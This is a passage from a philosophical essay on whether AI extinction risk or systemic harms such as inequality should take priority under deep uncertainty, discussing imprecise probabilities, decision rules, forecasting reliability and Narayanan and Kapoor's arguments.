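However, maximality also permits someone with the same beliefs to put extinction first, and the skeptic couldn't call that a mistake. To say that systemic harms matter more, she needs every probability in her set to be below 0.1%, which is the implied cap applied to the top of her range instead of to a single credence. To say they are ten times as important, she needs the whole range to be below 0.01%. Imprecise probabilities can make it reasonable to work on inequality, but they can't support the claim that inequality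 is "far more important" than extinction, at least for a reader who isn't sure that AI is normal technology.

The permission to choose either priority also doesn't mean that the two are equally good. If they were, making the systemic program slightly more effective would make it the better choice. But with a range of 0.001% to 10%, the program could become fifty times as effective and she could still choose either, because the break-even probability would rise only to 5%, which is still within the range.

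She could keep this permission even after getting strong evidence that AI will cause extinction. Suppose she learns something that is 99 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Updating each probability in her set by Bayes' rule would change her range to roughly 0.099% to 92%, and maximality would still allow her to put systemic harms first. If she had started with a range of 0 to 100%, even this evidence would not have changed it, a problem philosophers call *belief inertia*. Few people would think the choice was still open with a range that reached 92%, so either the bottom of her original range was too low or maximality permits too much.

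She has a better argument if she is uncertain about what the money would achieve. Mogensen doubts that altruists are obliged to fund efforts to improve the long-term future, such as work on the dangers of AI, because there is so little evidence that they succeed. Suppose a billion dollars might remove between none and a thousandth of the extinction risk. Even if her credence in extinction were exactly 5%, the money might prevent anywhere from zero to 400,000 expected deaths, so maximality would let her choose either priority. The cautious rule would now put systemic harms first, because in the worst case the chance of extinction is 10% and spending money to reduce it does nothing.

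That result depends on being sure that work on systemic harms does some good. If it might also achieve nothing, the cautious rule treats the two options as equal. Anyone who takes cluelessness seriously should have doubts about both, because it is also hard to know how a law on surveillance or biased software would affect later generations.

### Passing up a sure gain

Elga argues that no decision rule for imprecise beliefs is acceptable. If he is right, the skeptic has to give a single credence. He imagines someone who cares only about money and puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 10% to 80%. She knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with a single credence would take at least one, since A is worth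 taking below 60% and B above 40%. But maximality and E-admissibility make each bet optional, so she may turn down both and give up the guaranteed $5.

Something similar could happen to a foundation whose range for the chance of extinction is 0.001% to 10%. It moves a billion dollars from extinction research to work on surveillance, then moves the money back, losing a tenth of it. Maximality permits both moves. But the foundation ends up with only nine-tenths of the extinction research it started with, which is worse whatever the chance is.

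Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the cautious rule against Elga. Someone who follows the rule and thinks ahead will see that if she takes Bet A, she will also take Bet B and be sure of $5, whereas if she refuses A, she will also refuse B. She therefore takes both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged in an erratum that a rule of this kind avoids the problem. But this reply is little use to a skeptic who is confident that money can reduce extinction risk, because under the cautious rule she should put extinction first. The rule also has odd consequences elsewhere, and Mogensen notes that it can require people to pay to avoid free information.

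Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that a reasonable rule may permit someone to refuse both bets. This is a better reply for the skeptic, since maximality also permits her to take the sure gain when she foresees it. A foundation could similarly avoid wasting money by choosing one priority and keeping to it.

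Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* develops the philosopher Sarah Moss's suggestion that people with imprecise credences must identify with a precise one when they make a decision. If so, the critic could ask the skeptic which credence she identified with when she put systemic harms first. On the usual figures, it could not be above 0.1%. She might answer that she adopted this credence only for that decision, but she would still need a reason for choosing it over 1% or 5%.

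*Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 forum post that borrows Elga's title, defends his view and therefore rejects the argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another. But even if every rule for imprecise beliefs had some flaw, it wouldn't follow that the beliefs were irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same reasoning would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong.

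### Options that are good enough

Some engineers and policy analysts recommend a different rule when nobody has trustworthy probabilities. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call it *robust satisficing*. The decision maker first decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that would produce one in the widest set of circumstances.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines this rule together with the computer methods that RAND researchers developed for such problems. In one of its examples, two analysts compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of both. They generated 1,611 plausible scenarios, then measured each policy's *regret*, or how far it fell short of the best policy in a given scenario. They wanted a policy with low regret across many scenarios, without first deciding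 which scenario was most likely.

Suppose the skeptic counts a grant as good enough if it prevents at least half as many deaths as the best available grant. Work on systemic harms passes this test when the chance of extinction is at most 0.2%, and work on extinction passes when the chance is at least 0.05%. An even split passes at every probability, provided that splitting adds no overhead. Under robust satisficing, she should therefore divide the money.

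If she can't divide it, the answer depends on how she counts circumstances. If she counts each tenfold increase in probability equally, each kind of work is good enough in about 58% of the range. If she counts each percentage point equally, systemic work is good enough in 2% of the range and extinction work in more than 99%. Deciding how to count circumstances is much like assigning probabilities to them, which she has said she can't do. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this worry about robust satisficing in general, but suggest it may be answerable.

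They also ask why anyone should settle for a good enough option instead of looking for the most robust one. They defend the rule by comparing it to approval voting, in which each voter may approve several candidates and the one with the most approvals wins. Each scenario acts as a voter and approves every option that does well enough in it. The comparison is helpful, but in an election we know who the voters are and that each should count equally, while nobody knows how many votes a 10% chance of extinction should have.

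### Treating uncertainty as safety

Critics suspect that skeptics who stress how little anyone knows are treating ignorance as a reason for calm. The blogger Scott Alexander made this charge in 2023, and the AI Futures Project repeated it in its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accusing them of assuming that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should act as if they were certain it was safe. In support, the group cites COVID, arguing that people should have acted on their best guess once the conditions for a pandemic seemed to be in place.

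The charge is fair against anyone who argues that systemic harms must matter more because nobody knows the probability of extinction. Under maximality, a wide range leaves the choice open, and if money works equally well against both problems, the cautious rule favors spending it on extinction risk. But the charge is less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project concedes that they "make no explicit recommendations" about speculative risks, and only interprets them as telling policymakers not to focus on these risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also support research on such risks and policies that would help however AI develops, which would make little sense if they were certain that AI was safe.

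People can also make the opposite mistake. In an example from titotal, Ed knows almost nothing about volcanoes but puts the chance of a caldera-forming eruption at the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next fifty years at 5%, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 0.007%, so his modesty has led him to overstate the risk by a factor of roughly 700. A critic who says that nobody can rule out a 5% chance of extinction, and then argues as if the chance were 5%, is reasoning the same way.

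The comparison with COVID also leaves out a difference in the evidence. By March 2020, the virus was spreading, and earlier pandemics had shown what could follow. A reasonable range for the probability of a pandemic would probably have excluded very low values, so even someone who followed maximality would have had to take many precautions. With AI, the two sides disagree about whether the evidence rules out a probability of extinction below 0.1%.

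Still, a skeptic with a wide range can't use it to justify ignoring extinction. Some precautions are cheap enough to be worth taking at every probability she considers possible. Suppose that, per dollar, a measure removed a share of extinction risk more than a hundred times as large as the share of systemic harms her best program removes. The measure's break-even probability would then be below 0.001%, the bottom of her range, and under maximality she would have to fund it first.

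## Refusing to compare expected values

A skeptic who uses a range of probabilities still compares expected values, as the critic does, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison. They argue that nobody has a sound probability of extinction to start from, that nobody knows what the main policies would do, and that people disagree about what the outcomes are worth. A government that relied on such a calculation would be acting on guesses it couldn't justify to the people it governs. If they are right, the critic can't infer a low credence in catastrophe from their ranking, because they didn't calculate it from expected values. They would then need to explain how they reached the ranking.

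### The case against the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor make the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they still list among their foundational essays. They say a forecaster has three ways to persuade a skeptic. She can use induction, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers (the *reference class*). She can deduce the probability from a model of how the world works. Or she can offer her own judgment and ask the skeptic to trust it.

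Estimating a probability by induction requires similar past events, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI has none. Forecasters have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. A reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, suggested meetings between societies with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That comparison is useful only once AI is both smarter than people and separate from them, so it doesn't help with the hardest part of the forecast, which is whether AI will reach that point.

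Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that although no country had left the eurozone by 2015, a Greek exit would still have belonged to wider classes of events, such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI is much further from anything on record than a Greek exit was.

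Astronomers can deduce the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency to large impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

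This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to have measured the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Another reader, who put the chance of extinction at perhaps one in 10,000, asked what we should do if we learned that aliens would arrive in twenty years. We would have no reference class and hardly any theory, but it would still be foolish not to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that reliable news of aliens would be strong evidence, and that nobody has such news about superintelligence. Even so, the risk could be high even if we have no method for estimating it. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) calls the risk unquantifiable and adds that it would be unwise to discount the fears completely, and these two views are consistent.

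### What a track record can show

A forecaster with no method might ask people to trust her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with an example of two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never reports a figure below 1%. Call the accurate one F and the other G, and suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

F is better, but only about 1% of events let her show it. On those events, her expected lead under the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened) is of the order of 0.01. Over all events, it is therefore of the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. Luck matters far more than that. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so luck typically shifts the average of N scores by

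√(0.1 / N)

For this to be well below 0.0001, N has to be around 1 / 0.01⁴, which gives their figure of a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which squares the error, F's lead is only about 0.01³, so she needs about a trillion forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

That goes too far. The numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so either may score well just by getting easier ones. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A quicker check is to count how many of the forecast events happen. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should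 expect about three to happen, with only a 5% chance that none will. If none does, his estimates are probably too high.

Researchers could therefore find out whether forecasters overestimate the probability of rare events in general, but not whether they overestimate the probability of extinction by AI, because skill at forecasting floods or coups may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point. Nobody should believe a forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, even if she has an excellent record on elections. So their case depends mainly on the lack of a reference class, and the arithmetic about scores supports it less than they suggest.

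They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upward. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens loses infinitely many points. They argue that someone with a wide range of estimates should therefore lean toward the high end, and that the rules reward her for reporting the mean of her range when her "true belief" may be closer to the median. But an expected-value calculation requires the mean, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk for the critic's purposes.

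Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay deliberately leaves out reasons why forecasts might be too low. They argue that people who cite high estimates to justify restrictions carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable rule for a legislature deciding whether to ban something, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two risks is more important, because an estimate that is too low then does as much harm as one that is too high.

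### A forecaster's reply

Hickman (2024) answered them the following month in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She was a product manager at Metaculus and wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that people understand phrases like "very unlikely" very differently, and that numbers let them see where they disagree.

Hickman imagines one person who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance, so he raises his estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had already given it an 80% chance, so he raises his only to 10.2%.

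The first person's figures are inconsistent. If he gives the attack a 1% chance, and would put extinction at one in a thousand after it, then that sequence alone has a probability of one in 100,000, which is ten times his original figure for extinction by any route. To keep his original figure, his estimate after the attack can't exceed one in 10,000. This mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the first person had only said "very unlikely". It also shows that someone whose credence is one in a million has to stay fairly calm after almost any warning sign she can now imagine.

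Her evidence that such forecasts are accurate is weaker. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Within days the community's estimate was 34%. It was 45% in late January and 70% by February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. But forecasters could use troop movements and diplomatic statements, and they learned the answer within months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for events like this and want policymakers to use forecasts of AI's economic effects.

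The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hickman says much of the value to policymakers lies in identifying what might precede a catastrophe and deciding how much risk is unacceptable, and that the exact distribution of estimates matters less. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic activity. Hickman's sharpest criticism is that they have a model of their own. They say restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, and she asks by how much.

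### Uncertain effects and disputed values

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a good estimate of the probability of extinction wouldn't be enough to compare the expected values of policies. They argue that each policy's effects are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction", and that nobody can reliably measure the benefits society loses by restricting AI.

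A reader of AI as Normal Technology asked how, if nobody knows, Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions are likely to increase the risk. They can partly answer this, because the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s provide something like a reference class for their argument that relying on a few models creates shared weaknesses. But that precedent involves ordinary software, so it provides little evidence about whether licensing would help contain a superintelligence. Their forecast on that question depends on judgment as much as anyone's probability of extinction does.

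They also say that the value of an outcome depends on a person's morals, as the disagreement over future lives shows. This is a good reason for a government not to base its budget on 10^16 future people, but it gives little reason to refuse a comparison that counts only people alive now, since nearly every moral view gives their deaths great weight.

Lost freedom is harder to weigh. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast a law that requires a license to develop certain models with a grant for defenses against AI risks. The law may violate a principle of liberal democracy, and they don't see how anyone could quantify that.

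### What a government may restrict

The principle is that beliefs which reasonable people can reject don't justify restricting freedom. The narrow lexical rule on state coercion is based on it. Political philosophers, most famously John Rawls, have discussed versions of it as *public justification*. People who disagree deeply about religion or morality still have to live under the same laws, so each of them should be able to accept the reasons for those laws.

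Suppose a government banned open models because a panel of forecasters put the risk of extinction at 3%. A developer who lost her business could ask where the 3% came from. If the panel had chosen it because it felt about right, the government would have given her an order without a reason she could examine. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains some of the opposition to California's AI safety bill in 2024. The opponents included self-interested companies, but also scholars, many of whom felt that the state was overstepping its authority by acting on premises they didn't share.

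In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat the principle as a matter of degree. They set a higher bar for extraordinary measures but don't rule out precaution. For example, they call export controls on chips a modest intervention. They recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, but eventually rolled the restrictions back. They also note that Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

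If more drastic measures have to meet a higher standard, they presumably meet it with better evidence that the harm is serious and likely. An official who weighs that evidence in words rather than numbers is still judging how likely the harm is.

Someone worried about extinction could also apply the principle to companies that release powerful AI systems. A company that does so acts on the belief that its system is safe enough, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. The law often requires manufacturers to show that a medical device is safe before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that medical devices have a long record of hurting people, whereas catastrophic misalignment has none. The dispute is then about who has to prove what, which the principle alone doesn't settle.

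Even if it did, it would apply only to restrictions, so, like the lexical rule on coercion, it can't show that inequality matters more than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to work on extinction risk. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about" and that he is glad people are researching them. After the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote more than 13,000 words on such incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), looking for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

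### Policies that work even if one is wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit analysis and instead recommend *robustness*, which means preferring policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the key assumptions behind them prove wrong. In their 2024 essay, they put it slightly differently, recommending policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible".

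The reader who asked about Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence agreed, but asked whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. A robustness standard that is fair to both sides must require this. The table shows how policies fare under both low and high risk, using the effects that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe.

| Policy | If AI is normal technology | If AI might become an uncontrollable superintelligence |
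|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection and early warning systems | Helps | Helps |
| Licenses to build powerful AI | Harms, by concentrating the market | Might help to contain it |
| Promoting open models | Helps, by spreading defenses and competition | Might make it harder to control |

Only the first policy passes, yet Narayanan and Kapoor reject licenses and recommend that governments cautiously promote openness for now, while preparing to change course. Robustness can't explain why they treat licensing and openness differently. Public justification partly does, since licensing takes away a freedom and openness doesn't. The rest seems to come from their view that normal technology is the more likely future.

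Being ready to change course doesn't clearly favor openness. As they acknowledge, nobody can control how an open model spreads after its release, whereas a legislature can repeal a licensing law. They respond in the 2026 essay by warning that emergency powers over AI could become a permanent expansion of government. Either choice may be hard to undo, and deciding which mistake would be worse again requires some view of how likely each one is.

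*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, starts from the same uncertainty but draws a more urgent conclusion. It argues that deep uncertainty makes governments want to wait, but that waiting has its own risks. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree when it comes to government expertise and early warning. These policies make sense on either view of AI, but that doesn't determine how much money each should get. A funder dividing a budget between whistleblower protection and research on controlling AI systems still needs some way to rank them.

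### Ranking without numbers

People often rank risks without giving probabilities. In *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026), the AI researcher Oren Etzioni says that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping a laboratory and killing millions, it would be "no contest" and he would worry about the virus. He gives no probability for either. Because the stakes are the same in both cases, he only has to believe that the virus is more likely.

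Systemic harms and extinction have very different stakes, so knowing which is more likely doesn't settle which matters more. Almost everyone agrees that AI is more likely to worsen inequality than to kill everyone. But to conclude that systemic harms are "far more important", one has to make at least a rough comparison of expected values, judging that extinction is so much less likely, or so much harder to prevent, that this makes up for how much worse it would be.

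Narayanan and Kapoor could say that they don't use "important" to compare expected values. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* (2026) makes a comparison in its headline but denies that any empirical method can give a probability of extinction. The column says only that the surrender of human judgment to machines may be the "more immediate" danger, which is a claim about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor might similarly mean that if AI is normal technology, governments should organize their policies around systemic harms, because such technologies have usually caused those harms. They could then keep the ranking without calculating expected values. But the ranking would no longer help a funder who doubts the normal-technology view decide where to spend her next dollar.

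### Acting as if one had a probability

One general argument is that someone who refuses to state a probability still acts on one. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied plans for making decisions when the true state of the world is unknown. One plan *beats* another if it does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. Suppose that there are finitely many states, that each result has a number for how good it is, and that the decision maker can choose between options by lottery. Then every plan that no other plan beats has the highest expected value for some assignment of probabilities to the states. Someone who follows such a plan acts as if she held those probabilities, even if she has never thought about them.

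With infinitely many states, the result needs further conditions, and some unbeaten plans match only a limit of such probabilities. For instance, a statistician who estimates a population's average height by her sample's average acts like someone whose opinion before sampling was spread ever more thinly over all possible heights.

Suppose that either AI will kill everyone unless somebody prevents it, or there is no such danger. A foundation has two offices with a billion dollars each, and neither will discuss probabilities. Either office can fund work on systemic harms that is worth 8,000 lives whether or not the danger is real. The first office could instead fund an extinction program that would save 8 million lives on average if the danger is real. The second could fund one that would save 800,000 on average in that case. The first office chooses systemic work, and the second chooses its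 extinction program.

Had each office made the opposite choice, the foundation would have done the same amount of systemic work and, if the danger is real, saved 7.2 million more lives on average. No probability of danger could justify its actual plan, because the first office's choice makes sense only if that probability is 0.1% or below, and the second office's only if it is 1% or above. Even someone who refuses to weigh lives against liberties should prefer the swap, because it saves more lives without protecting liberties any less. Governments spend money on AI risk through many agencies, so if none of them compares the two kinds of work, they will probably waste money in this way.

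But Wald's result doesn't let us infer what probability the foundation believes. If both offices had chosen systemic work, their choices would fit any probability from zero to 0.1%, or a higher one combined with a lower value on the lives at stake. The foundation could also avoid waste without thinking about probability at all, by agreeing on the most it would pay for a given reduction in extinction risk and applying that limit in both offices. The critic could calculate a probability from that limit only by adding assumptions about values, which the foundation might reject.

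### Values without a common scale

Wald's result assumes that every outcome has a number for how good it is. The best theoretical argument for refusal is that this assumption is false. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without *completeness*, the assumption that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the standard axioms, and hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality. Without it, a person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between the two.

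The philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Suppose everyone knew that the chance of extinction was 0.001%, and that a billion dollars spent on reducing it would prevent 80 expected deaths. The same money could keep 500 local newspapers open. The skeptic finds neither grant better, and she still finds neither better if the money would save 501 newspapers. As with a wide range of probabilities, this means that the original two grants weren't equally good. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. This argument differs from the case for imprecise probabilities because she knows the probability exactly, and more evidence about AI wouldn't help her compare the grants.

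Raz also thinks that valuing some things partly consists in refusing to trade them, so someone who would consider giving up a friend for enough money doesn't fully understand friendship. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly doubt that anyone can put a number on a violation of liberal principle. But someone who refuses to put a number on a value may still have to choose between it and something else. A person who would never sell a friendship can miss a friend's birthday to drive an injured stranger to the hospital without misunderstanding friendship.

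If the skeptic says that the two kinds of work are incommensurable, she can no longer rank one above the other, just as under maximality. She may still fund newspapers, but she can't say that they matter more than work on extinction risk.

Incommensurability also has limits. If the chance of extinction were 50%, the same billion dollars would prevent 4 million expected deaths, and almost everyone would choose that over 500 newspapers. If the probability then fell by 1% of its current value at each step, it would reach 0.001% after about 1,100 steps. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that, in series like this one, such a small change can't make two comparable things incomparable. If she is right, the two grants are still comparable at 0.001%, even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such things *on a par*.

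The argument resembles the puzzle in which losing one hair never makes a man bald, so critics can doubt that it proves anything about the end of the series. The philosopher John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague in cases like this. On his view, extinction research would be clearly better at high probabilities, newspapers might be clearly better at very low ones, and there would be no definite answer in between. None of these views gives the skeptic a reason to choose the newspapers at 50%.

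Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a sound estimate of 10% would make extinction a top priority. If a skeptic agrees and would rank extinction first at 10%, her threshold for changing her ranking is at most 10%, even if that threshold is vague. Her current ranking doesn't show that her credence is below the threshold. She can consistently say that the evidence supports no credence, and the critic has no way to infer one.

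The skeptic can't say that the risk is below the level at which she would rank extinction first, since that would be an estimate. She can defend her ranking only as a choice that nobody has shown to be mistaken, and a funder who puts extinction first can defend the opposite ranking in the same way. The critic can still ask her what evidence would make her switch, and she doesn't need a probability to answer.
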